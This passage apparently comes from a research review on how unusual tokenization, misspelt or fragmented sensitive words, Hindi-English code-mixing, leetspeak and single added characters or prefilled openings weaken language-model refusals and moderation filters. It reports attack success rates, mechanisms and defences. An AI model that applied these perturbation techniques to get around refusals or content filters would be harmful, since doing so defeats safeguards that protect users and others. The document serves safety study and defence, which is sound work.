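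The claim about the small scale of safety training is harder to defend. Ordinary instruction tuning also uses relatively little data with canonical tokens, yet Zheng and colleagues found that it taught models to answer fluently even when every character was a separate token. A small amount of training can therefore generalize to tokenizations very different from those it contains. Refusal may generalize less easily because the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas it can reply fluently to almost anything. LlamaGuard's errors also suggest that the amount of safety training is not the whole explanation, since developers train such classifiers extensively just to detect harmful content.

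A better test would vary the amount of safety data while keeping all its tokens canonical. If adding data made refusals more reliable under unusual splits, the amount of data would matter. Otherwise, the lack of variety in the tokens would be the more likely cause of the failures. Geh and colleagues did not run this experiment.

It is also uncertain whether refusal is more fragile than other abilities. Steger and colleagues found that random non-canonical tokenizations lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with canonical tokens, by 29.8%. Training on canonical tokens can evidently leave other learned behaviour vulnerable too, which fits the general idea behind the argument. Understanding and refusal are also hard to compare because Geh and colleagues measured understanding with random tokenizations, while most of their evidence about refusal comes from tokenizations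 chosen by a search. A search aimed at understanding might have damaged it just as badly. The high StrongREJECT scores do show that the models still understood many of the harmful requests, so the gap is real for those tokenizations, but the scores don't show that refusal generally fails before understanding does.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for facts that developers try to change or delete after training. The original answer came back under 38.6% of alternative tokenizations. The parallel with safety training is loose, because these edits were narrow changes to selected parts of a model, and the paper found that fine-tuning suppressed the old answers more effectively across different tokenizations.

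Some newer models learn to refuse before safety training begins, which further complicates the argument. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to three base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The study suggests that developers may now filter harmful material out of pretraining data or add examples of safe behaviour to it. Later training increased refusals in all three models.

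If Geh and colleagues are right about scale, refusals that a model learns in pretraining should persist under unusual splits more reliably than those it learns afterwards. Qwen's base model would be a good test of this prediction, but the study of that model used only direct requests and did not change how they were split into tokens.

### Newer models and practical risk

The three chat models in the main experiments date from 2024 and are small by current standards. No published study appears to have repeated the refusal tests on leading models from 2026 while keeping the text identical. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a research agenda posted on LessWrong in 2026, expresses uncertainty about whether frontier models have the same sensitivity.

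More capable models might be more or less vulnerable to unusual splits. They usually understand these splits better, so they could give more useful answers to harmful requests when refusal fails, but they might also recognize the harm more reliably. Tests of ability can't show which is the case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers newer Qwen and Gemma models, for example, but does not measure refusal. It also notes that the safety effect has been demonstrated only in English. In languages where models lose the meaning sooner, fewer tokenizations may both avoid a refusal and get a useful answer.

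The practical risk to hosted models is limited because most services accept only text, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) notes. The search also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to possible responses, which many companies do not reveal. A service that accepts tokens could convert them back to text and tokenize it again, although this defence has complications.

People who run an open model themselves can choose how its input is split into tokens, but Jain and colleagues point out that they could also remove its safety training by fine-tuning it. Unusual tokenization therefore gives them little new power. It is mainly useful as evidence of how narrowly a model has learned to refuse.

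Hosted models can still encounter non-canonical tokens in their own output. In an informal test, a commenter on the LessWrong agenda asked a small Llama model to write "key" immediately followed by "board". All eight responses that spelled "keyboard" used non-canonical tokens, although the model's vocabulary has a single token for the word. The commenter also found that such tokens made up 0% to 5% of models' output, depending on the context, and almost none of their output for English prompts. Larger models produced fewer of them in the commenter's tests, but the agenda's team saw no such trend in its own experiments.

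A model reads its earlier output as it continues a response, so these tokens enter its input without any action by the user. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* raises the possibility that they also affect systems in which models pass messages to one another. It is still unknown whether they occur often enough to weaken refusal.

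## What happens to refusal when a sensitive word is misspelt or broken up?

Giving a model unusual tokens for the same text requires direct access to its input, but anyone can misspell a word. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a paper on how typos disturb tools that monitor a model's internal state, cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. Models usually understand such inputs, but when the words that make a request harmful are misspelt, some models answer requests they would normally refuse.

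### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is normally one token. With an extra "e" it becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Neither piece relates to age, and "you" is a common word with its own meaning.

A misspelling disrupts a word most when the word is normally a single token. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because a typo ("doctro" for "doctor") replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces. A tokenizer that splits words into smaller pieces keeps more of those pieces unchanged.

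Models can often work out the intended word despite a misspelling. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that each model had answered correctly, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly, the 9-billion version 93% and the 27-billion version 95%. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 had more trouble recognising a misspelt word than a correctly spelt one split into unusual pieces.

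Tsuji and colleagues also separated the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the extra token. For every misspelt input, they made a correctly spelt one with the same number of tokens, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". They then looked for neurons (single units of a feedforward network) that were more active for the misspelling than for both the normal and the split version. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so these neurons are not specific to typos. For research on refusal, the matched split is more useful than the neuron results, because refusal experiments need the same control.

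### Breaking up sensitive words on purpose

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) propose that when an edit breaks a sensitive word into pieces, the model fails to begin a refusal because safety training contains no examples of words in such pieces. They tested this on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

Refusals usually open with the same few words, so the first token of a reply is an early sign of whether the model will refuse. Li and colleagues took requests from the HarmBench test set that the models had refused and ran an automatic search for edits that fragment the sensitive words. The edits flipped the first token away from refusal for 80–100% of these requests, but only 48% of the flips led to harmful output, ranging from 29% to 65% across models. A model can begin as if to comply and then refuse,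 misread the request or write something harmless.

These ranges mean that the edits produced harmful output for between about a quarter and two thirds of the refused requests, depending on the model. Three judges ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but Li and colleagues estimate that the absolute rates could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction.

The first token predicted behaviour better for some models than for others. Li and colleagues measured this using AUC, a statistic for which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap between refusal and compliance at the first token predicted behaviour with an AUC of 0.84 for all models together and 0.66 to 0.98 for individual models. Counting only flipped first tokens would therefore overstate the harm, by different amounts for different models.

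To check the claim about training data, the researchers scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The scan caught at least 99% of test examples that were as fragmented as the attacks. If the 30,000 examples are a random sample, fragmented prompts make up less than about one in 10,000 of such data, at 95% confidence. Companies' private training data could be different. The lack of fragmented prompts also can't fully explain why refusal fails, because adding them to training did not reliably restore refusal in the researchers' tests.

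Li and colleagues then changed selected words and traced the disruption to the sensitive ones. A few randomly placed typos in a request are therefore unlikely to have the same effect. The experiment does not establish whether the unusual tokens or the unusual spelling caused the disruption.

### Finding the layers involved

Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the refusal signal is disrupted. Activations are the vectors that a model computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. The method copies some of them from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark:

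1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome", but replace the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and other positions in the text.

If the answer becomes "Paris", the copied activations contained enough information about the landmark to change the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, explains that if the answer stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere. The prompts are otherwise identical, so copying the activations does not disturb the model's information about the language or the type of question.

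A researcher can study refusal by pairing a normally spelt request that the model refuses with a fragmented version that it answers. Copying activations from the normal run into the fragmented one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these tests can give different results. For example, if a refusal needs two signals at once, restoring only one would not bring the refusal back, but disrupting either one would prevent it.

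Li and colleagues located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model. The problem could start earlier, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation copied from a late layer already includes the effects of every earlier layer. Copying a late activation could therefore restore a refusal even if the model had failed much earlier to put the sensitive word back together.

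### Hindi, English and spelling by sound

People who mix languages online often write both in one alphabet and spell words by their sound, such as "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of writing weakens refusal. They took 460 harmful requests, 20 from each of 23 categories, and wrote three versions of each:

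- an English version, which presents the request as a hypothetical scenario
- a code-mixed version, which combines Hindi and English in Latin letters
- a misspelt version, which is also code-mixed but spells key sensitive words by sound

Four models responded to each version at six settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was relevant to the original request. Its judgments agreed closely with human annotators' on samples from two conditions. The relevance rate excludes refusals, so it measures how often the model understood the request when it didn't refuse.

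The table shows the results for English, code-mixed and misspelt requests, in that order.

| Model | Harmful responses | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 10.4% → 24.8% → 49.7% | 100% → 99.4% → 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% → 34.3% → 62.8% | 98.8% → 98.5% → 94.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5% → 65.0% → 54.7% | 98.4% → 89.4% → 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% → 74.1% → 68.0% | 98.8% → 94.0% → 74.5% |

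Mixing languages alone raised the rate of harmful responses in every model, by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o-mini, 28 for Llama, 41 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. Misspelling words in the mixed-language requests raised the rate by another 25 points for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 28 for Llama, but lowered it by 10 for Gemma and 6 for Mistral. Aswal and Jaiswal write that the rate increases from English to misspelt mixed-language requests in all four models, but Mistral's increase is 0.4 points, effectively zero.

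The difference may be due to how well each model understood the misspelt requests, as measured by the relevance of its replies. ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama almost always understood them, whereas about a third of Gemma's replies and a quarter of Mistral's were irrelevant. Aswal and Jaiswal note that misspelling most affected the models with better multilingual ability. Mistral also had fewer refusals for misspelling to reduce, since it relies on a system prompt (general instructions placed before the conversation) instead of explicit safety training and answered two thirds of the English requests.

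The experiment does not fully separate misspelling from language mixing. Aswal and Jaiswal did not test misspelt requests written only in English, where misspelling might have a smaller effect because the rest of the text is familiar. Their misspelt sample prompt also uses Hindi for several words that are in English in the correctly spelt one, including one of the sensitive words, so part of the 25- and 28-point increases may come from the additional Hindi.

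A comparison with CSRT, another code-mixing method, which combines English with nine other languages, confirms that mixing languages has an effect of its own. With the same hypothetical framing, CSRT produced harmful response rates of 23% for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 31% for Llama, close to those for correctly spelt Hindi and English. However, only 56% and 43% of the replies, respectively, were relevant, so the models understood this mixture much less well.

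Aswal and Jaiswal also combined the requests with four jailbreak templates, which are standard instructions that tell a model to play a character without rules. Gemma and Mistral answered more requests with the templates, but ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama never answered more than 22% of any version of the requests, whichever template was used. Llama answered 62.8% of the misspelt requests without a template and at most 21% with one. This fits Geh and colleagues' suggestion that safety training against known jailbreaks can still work when the request inside them looks unusual.

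Mixing languages caused a statistically significant increase in nine of the 20 combinations of model and template, counting no template as one of the options. Misspelling caused a further significant increase in only two, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama without a template.

### Filters and image generators

OpenAI's moderation service, which labels harmful text, flagged about 61% of the harmful English requests and 7.4% of the misspelt requests that mixed Hindi and English. Aswal and Jaiswal give no figure for correctly spelt mixed requests, so the drop could come from the Hindi, the misspelling or both.

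Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Computer-generated attack strings usually have high perplexity, so a filter based on it can detect them easily. In one test of such a filter, the harmful misspelt requests had an average perplexity of 420, compared with 23 for the English versions. But harmless requests rewritten in the same style averaged 440. A filter strict enough to block the harmful requests would therefore also block harmless requests from ordinary people who write this way.

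For image generators, the researchers used prompts in five categories: religious hatred, caste hatred, gore, self-harm and harmful social media content. The three models were ChatGPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana Pro, which Google based on Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging the rates for the five categories gives these results without a jailbreak template:

| Model | English | Code-mixed | Misspelt |
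|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 22% | 32% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 32% | 21% | 26% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 51% | 67% |

Each category has about 20 prompts, so one prompt changes a category's rate by about 5 percentage points, and small differences mean little. ChatGPT-4o-mini's increase for self-harm is too large to dismiss. Its rate was 15% in English, 20% with mixed languages and 85% with misspelling. Nano Banana Pro's rate for caste hatred rose from 5% in English to 10% with mixed languages and 45% with misspelling, but misspelling lowered its rate for self-harm from 70% to 65%.

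Gemini 2.5 Flash Image became safer when the prompts mixed languages, although the model itself refused less often. It refused 34 English prompts, 27 mixed ones and 23 misspelt ones, while a separate content filter blocked 39, 58 and 53 respectively. Google's filter also processes the model's output, which may explain why unusual spelling in the prompt got past it less easily than it got past OpenAI's text filter.

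### Why misspelling weakens refusal in Llama

Aswal and Jaiswal argue that when a sensitive word is misspelt, the tokenizer breaks it into harmless pieces that no longer trigger a refusal, even though the model can still tell what the request means. They tested this explanation on Llama 3 in three ways.

They began with integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each input token contributed to a particular output, in this case a refusal. In English and code-mixed prompts, sensitive English words had high scores in the early layers, and some kept them until at least layer 16 of 32. In misspelt prompts, the pieces of these words had low scores.

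This analysis is weak evidence. The researchers chose prompts for which misspelling had worked much better than code-mixing, so the pattern may be less common in other prompts. They also removed every token with a score between −0.20 and 0.20 from their plots. A word with a score of 0.30 would therefore disappear if it split into two pieces scoring 0.15 each, even though its total contribution had not changed. Translation also complicates the analysis, because *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found that correctly spelt code-mixing lowers the scores of sensitive words too.

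Next, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in English. The probes were about 99% accurate in every layer. The researchers then applied them to misspelt requests without retraining. Accuracy started at about 50%, equal to guessing, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

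The probes' high accuracy in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the tokenizer explanation. If the broken words had kept the model from detecting the harm, the probes should have failed there too. Llama apparently represented harmful misspelt requests much like harmful English ones but still answered many of them. The drop in accuracy in the late layers fits the activation patching results of Li and colleagues, who also found the disruption near the end of the model.

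But the probes may have failed in the late layers even though the model still represented the harm there, in a form that probes trained on English could not detect. Late layers also compute the next words of the reply, which may be Hindi when the prompt is partly Hindi. Testing the probes on correctly spelt mixed-language prompts would have shown whether misspelling caused the failure.

The researchers then retrained Llama to treat the two versions alike. They left layers 0 to 17 unchanged and trained the later ones to reduce two penalties:

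- internal penalty = average over the trained layers of 1 − cos(h_English, h_misspelt)
- output penalty = τ² × KL(p_English ‖ p_misspelt)

In the internal penalty, h is the model's average activation for a prompt. The penalty is zero when the two activations point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. In the output penalty, p is the set of probabilities for the next token, and KL measures the difference between two such sets, which is zero when they are identical. The temperature τ, set to 2, evens out the probabilities so that less likely tokens also count. The training used the original model's response to the English version as a fixed target. It needed no labelled refusals because the model already refused most of the English requests.

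They tested the retrained models on 521 other requests, which a fine-tuned model had converted to the misspelt form automatically.

| Training | Harmful responses | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Internal penalty only | 40% | 42% |
| Output penalty only | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

The internal penalty restored the probes' accuracy in the late layers, but it barely improved safety and badly damaged the replies. So the activations that the probes read are not enough to produce a refusal. The output penalty reduced harmful responses by more than half and restored most of the probes' accuracy as a side effect. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that matching the output, rather than the internal geometry, transfers refusal to misspelt requests.

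Training only the later layers brought many refusals back, which is the best evidence in the study that Llama retains enough information to refuse misspelt requests. This does not show that the failure begins in those layers, because the researchers never trained the earlier ones instead. They also do not report whether the retrained model refused harmless requests more often, and the relevance rate can't measure this because it leaves refusals out.

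### When the model no longer understands

Heavier changes to spelling can make models less harmful by making requests unreadable. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and six altered forms. An automated judge sorted the responses into harmful answers, safe responses, failures to understand and unclear cases.

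One altered form added emoji and used leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Harmful answers fell from 22.9% to 2.4%, while failures to understand rose from 0.3% to 36.5%. In one case, Mistral 7B misread the leetspeak version of "step-by-step" as an image size, 573 by 573 pixels. Without a separate category, these failures could look like an improvement in safety.

Maddula found that of the 343 original requests that drew harmful answers, the models failed to understand 242 when they were written in leetspeak, answered 67 safely and still gave harmful answers to 26. Leetspeak produced 36 harmful answers in all, so only 10 of the other 1,157 responses became harmful. The models found homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look almost the same as the original ones, easier to read, and failed to understand 6.3% of those requests. Homoglyphs made 46 of the 1,157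 responses harmful, or 4%.

These rates are far lower than those in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Aswal and Jaiswal. Maddula altered the text by fixed rules, while Li and colleagues searched for effective edits and Aswal and Jaiswal chose the sensitive words by hand. Selective edits leave the rest of the sentence intact, which gives the model context for working out the misspelt word. Maddula's results may also overstate how often models failed to understand the text, because the automated judge labelled answers as failures to understand more often than a human annotator did. Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful answers, so the overall averages are weak evidence about models that refuse reliably.

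Ordinary errors can also make a model's response safer. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, tested several open models on harmful requests altered with realistic typos and paraphrases. Some changes led a model to refuse a request it had previously answered unsafely, and others did the reverse. The average refusal rate can therefore stay the same even when small errors change the outcome for many individual requests.

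## Why can a single space, bracket or punctuation mark change a refusal?

A refusal can depend on characters outside the request as well as on the spelling of the request itself. In 2024, researchers found that adding one space after the chat template made some open models answer almost every harmful request. Those models are now old, but the experiment still shows how much a refusal can depend on how the reply begins.

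### A space at the end of the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered the effect by accident when an error in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna's template. The template ends with "ASSISTANT:" and the model's reply follows, so the extra space takes the place of the reply's first character.

The researchers then tested 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on other models. A later version of the paper (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) added the original Llama and two larger models, Mixtral and Qwen2-72B. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

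| Model | Normal template | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |

An answer was labeled "harmful" simply if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. Because phrase matching can greatly overstate harm, the researchers read 80 outputs and agreed with the automatic label for 74. The other six included harmless text, refusals in other languages, and gibberish. They read about ten outputs from each model, too few to estimate a reliable error rate for any one model. Some answers that counted as harmful were also feeble, such as Vicuna's response to a request for fake news, which said that the moon had landed on the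 White House.

The space has to be at the very end of the template. When Lin and colleagues put it at the start of Vicuna's template, or just before or after the user's message, the rate stayed at 3%. Double spaces between the parts of the template also left it at 3%, and line breaks lowered it to 1%. Someone who types an extra space into a chat window is therefore unlikely to cause this failure. A developer could cause it with a mistake in the template, and a customer could cause it on a service that allows prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply.

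### From a lone space to a numbered list

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the way tokenizers treat spaces. Before a tokenizer learns its vocabulary, it usually splits the training text just before each space. Xu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) that the learned tokens can then begin with a space but can't end with one. The phrase "the black cat" typically becomes "the", " black" and " cat", with each space attached to the word after it.

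A prompt that ends in a space, like the proverb given to GPT-2, therefore stops partway through the token that would normally come next. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt ends in "natural language processin", and a small Llama 3.2 model gave the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002. "Processing" was always a single token in the model's training text, so the pieces "process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing". Similarly, a lone space is evidence that the next token is not an ordinary word.

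Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text with six tokenizers to find out what follows a lone space. The next token was a number 96% to 100% of the time for five of the tokenizers and 53% of the time for Falcon's. Many tokenizers keep a number separate from the space in front of it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that Llama 3.1 8B tokenizes numbered answer options this way. Lone spaces therefore come before years and prices as well as list numbers, but at the start of a reply to a "how to" request, the most natural number is the 1 of a numbered list.

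The models' replies partly fit this account. Without the added space, none of the nine models with 6 to 8 billion parameters began a reply with a number. With the space, Guanaco began 98% of its replies with a number, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%.

A list makes a refusal less likely because helpful answers often use lists. In a collection of 365,184 chatbot replies from which refusals had been removed, Lin and colleagues found numbered lists in about 27%. Once a model has written "1.", it will most likely continue with the first item rather than an apology.

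Safety training may make refusal depend heavily on the first few words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained to explain why a request is harmful with models trained to give a fixed refusal statement before the same kind of explanation. The fixed statement concentrated first-token probability on fewer options when the request was harmful or merely looked harmful, and it made models refuse more harmless requests. This fits the idea that models learn refusal partly as a standard opening, which an unexpected first character can displace.

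### Why Llama 2 resisted the space

The tokenizer alone can't explain the failure, because Llama 2 and Vicuna use the same one, and the space completely undid Vicuna's refusals without affecting Llama 2's. Llama 2 began every reply with a space token, so when the researchers supplied the space, it continued with a word as usual. They suggest that it learned this pattern during fine-tuning.

To test whether familiarity with the space matters, researchers trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token in front of each sample for only one copy. When they added a space to the template, the copy trained without the extra space gave harmful answers to 99% of requests, and the copy trained with it to 23%. The large difference is good evidence that familiarity matters, but 23% is still far above the original Vicuna's 3% with its normal template.

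The list explanation fits other models less well. ChatGLM's rate rose from 8% to 62%, but its answers usually began with a letter, not a number. Falcon's began with punctuation. The original Llama and MPT began with another space, so a count of first tokens can't show whether a list followed. A large change in a model's predictions also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The space changed most of MPT's top predictions for the first token, yet its rate rose by only six percentage points.

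### Why other characters also worked

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other characters at the end of the template. The table shows some of the results. Every answer without a refusal phrase again counts as harmful.

| Added character | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Hashtag | 87% | 71% | 0% |
| Parenthesis | 60% | 31% | 2% |
| Double quotation mark | 41% | 43% | 0% |
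| Line break | 26% | 53% | 0% |
| Full stop | 14% | 31% | 0% |
| Question mark | 8% | 12% | 0% |

The list explanation can't account for all of these characters, because numbers don't usually follow them. When the researchers examined another group of effective single characters in web text, letters were the most common next tokens for three of the tokenizers. They conclude more generally that the model associates each character with the contexts in which it appeared during pretraining, and that these associations can override the training to refuse. A simpler possible explanation is that any unexpected character prevents the reply from starting with the exact words the model has learned to use for a refusal.

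The copy of Vicuna fine-tuned with spaces was still vulnerable to other punctuation, which fits both explanations. It had learned how a reply continues after a space, but not after a hashtag or a bracket. The percentages for other punctuation probably overstate the harm, because the researchers found that it produced gibberish more often than the space did.

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the importance of the last token. A model predicts the next token from the last position in its input. In their simplified version, the attention weight that this position gives to an earlier position j is

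A_j = exp(xᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(xᵀHx_r)

where x is the vector at the last position, x_j is the vector at position j, and H is a matrix of learned weights. The sum runs over every position, including the last. An added token puts its own vector, s, in the place of x. The argument then has three steps:

1. Choose s so that sᵀHq = 0 for the vector q of every token that matters to the safety decision. The numerator for each of those tokens is then exp(0), or 1.
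2. Make s longer. This increases exp(sᵀHs), the term in the denominator for the added token itself, without changing the numerators.
3. The weight on every safety-relevant token can then be as close to zero as one likes.

The proof assumes that H is positive definite, so sᵀHs is positive, and that there are fewer safety-relevant vectors than dimensions in each vector. Under those conditions, one added token could hide the dangerous part of a request from the last position. But the proof covers a single attention calculation and lets s be any vector. It does not show that the vector for a space, or any other real token, would have this effect.

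### Two ways to begin with "Okay"

More recent work by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gives better evidence that the effect of a reply's opening comes from the training data. They supplied the first few tokens of a reply and let a base model write the rest. They tested Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe requests, and collected eight responses to each. The WildGuard classifier judged separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

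| Supplied opening | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The two forms of "Okay" differ only in the punctuation and spacing before the word, but the model's refusal rate with one is more than double its rate with the other. The second form is also more selective, since the model refuses fewer harmless requests. When responses began with "I'm sorry", all but seven of about 1,600 responses to unsafe requests were refusals, but the model also refused many harmless requests.

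Wang and colleagues link the difference to synthetic reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Olmo's data included these traces late in pretraining, and 83% of them began with "Okay". When "Okay" begins a new paragraph, Olmo tends to discuss the request before deciding how to respond. Its responses averaged about 600 tokens, compared with 140 when "Okay" followed a space. Wang and colleagues also searched training documents for the activations most similar to Olmo's at the end of the opening. All of them came from reasoning traces when "Okay" began a new paragraph, compared with 25% when it followed a space.

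To test whether such associations change behaviour, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model. When its replies began with "Chicken" in a new paragraph, the retrained model scored 37.2% on a mathematics test, close to the 38.3% it scored with "Okay". A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with "Chicken". Training can therefore give an arbitrary word the effect of a familiar opening. However, the experiment measured mathematics, so the link between particular documents and refusal is less certain.

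The effect of an opening also differs between models. In two Qwen3 base models, starting a new paragraph with "Okay" lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests. Such differences would be expected if the effect depends on each model's training data, but they mean that no opening is safe for every model. Wang and colleagues tested these base models without a chat template, and later safety training could strengthen or weaken the effect.

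### Brackets and quotation marks

The direct tests of how brackets affect refusal put the bracket at the start of the model's reply, a method called prefilling, not around the user's words. Besides the parenthesis in the table above, Lin and colleagues tested several kinds of bracket this way on the commercial models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Added character | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
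|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19% |
| Space | 0% | 15% |
| `[` | 18% | 26% |
| `(` | 13% | 25% |
| `{` | 4% | 27% |
| The digit 1 | 28% | 58% |

The square bracket clearly affected Claude. GPT-3.5's increases of six to eight percentage points are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 requests. The digit had a much larger effect than the space on both models. This supports the later part of the list explanation, that beginning a list can weaken refusal even in a model that does not begin one after a space.

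No published study appears to have put brackets or quotation marks around otherwise unchanged harmful requests and measured refusal. The nearest evidence is the test in which a space before or after the user's message made no difference to Vicuna. Brackets and quotation marks could still have an effect, because they can change the first token of the word that follows, as in the experiments on phantom edits. Quotation marks can also change the meaning by suggesting that the user is quoting the request instead of making it. An experiment would need to separate these effects, for example by comparing brackets with a re-segmentation that changes the same tokens.

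Brackets appear in defences against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. One defence in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, puts the user's task in square brackets and tells the agent to follow only the instruction inside them. This is meant to stop the agent from obeying the wrong source, not to make it refuse harmful requests. Any benefit could come from the written instruction rather than the brackets.

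Refusal is sensitive to changes of wording too. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each in 25 ways, such as by giving the model a role or asking for less detail. The study did not test punctuation. The models still refused 95.6% and 94.7% of the variants, respectively, but 27.7% of the GPT-4o requests and 31.8% of the GPT-4.1 requests had at least one variant that drew a full or partial answer. If GPT-4o's failures had been spread randomly, about 67% of its requests would have had one, so the failures were concentrated in certain requests. The content of the request mattered more than the type of rewording.

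### Formatting and accuracy

Most research on prompt format measures whether models answer questions correctly, not whether they refuse. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

Developers often put several solved examples in a prompt before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated these examples, trying 30 options, including brackets. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

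| Model | Worst character | Best character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored lowest with a closing parenthesis. The range of scores exaggerates the typical effect because it compares only the highest and lowest of 30 results. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, far above its score with the worst character. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the four open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 percentage points.

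These losses may occur because an unusual separator makes it harder for the model to identify where one example ends and the next begins. Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a common-sense test from 29.9% to 57.8%. A single harmful request without examples has no such boundaries, so this explanation would not apply to it.

In some other tasks, the choice of delimiter made little difference. *Mind the Gap* found that putting answer letters in parentheses changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by less than one percentage point, while including the space in the same token as the letter raised it by about two points. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) planted a wrong number in small models' arithmetic and varied the marker in front of it. With an unfamiliar marker in square brackets, the models gave the planted number at least 99.5% of the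 time. For Qwen, this was about as often as with the standard marker, and for Llama it was more often. *Think in Sentences* (2026), however, inserted markers between sentences to improve performance and got better results from distinctive tags than from ordinary words, with mixed results from punctuation.

A model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of its refusals, because the same character can affect the two very differently. When Lin and colleagues added a space to Mistral-7B's template, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 21% to 58%.

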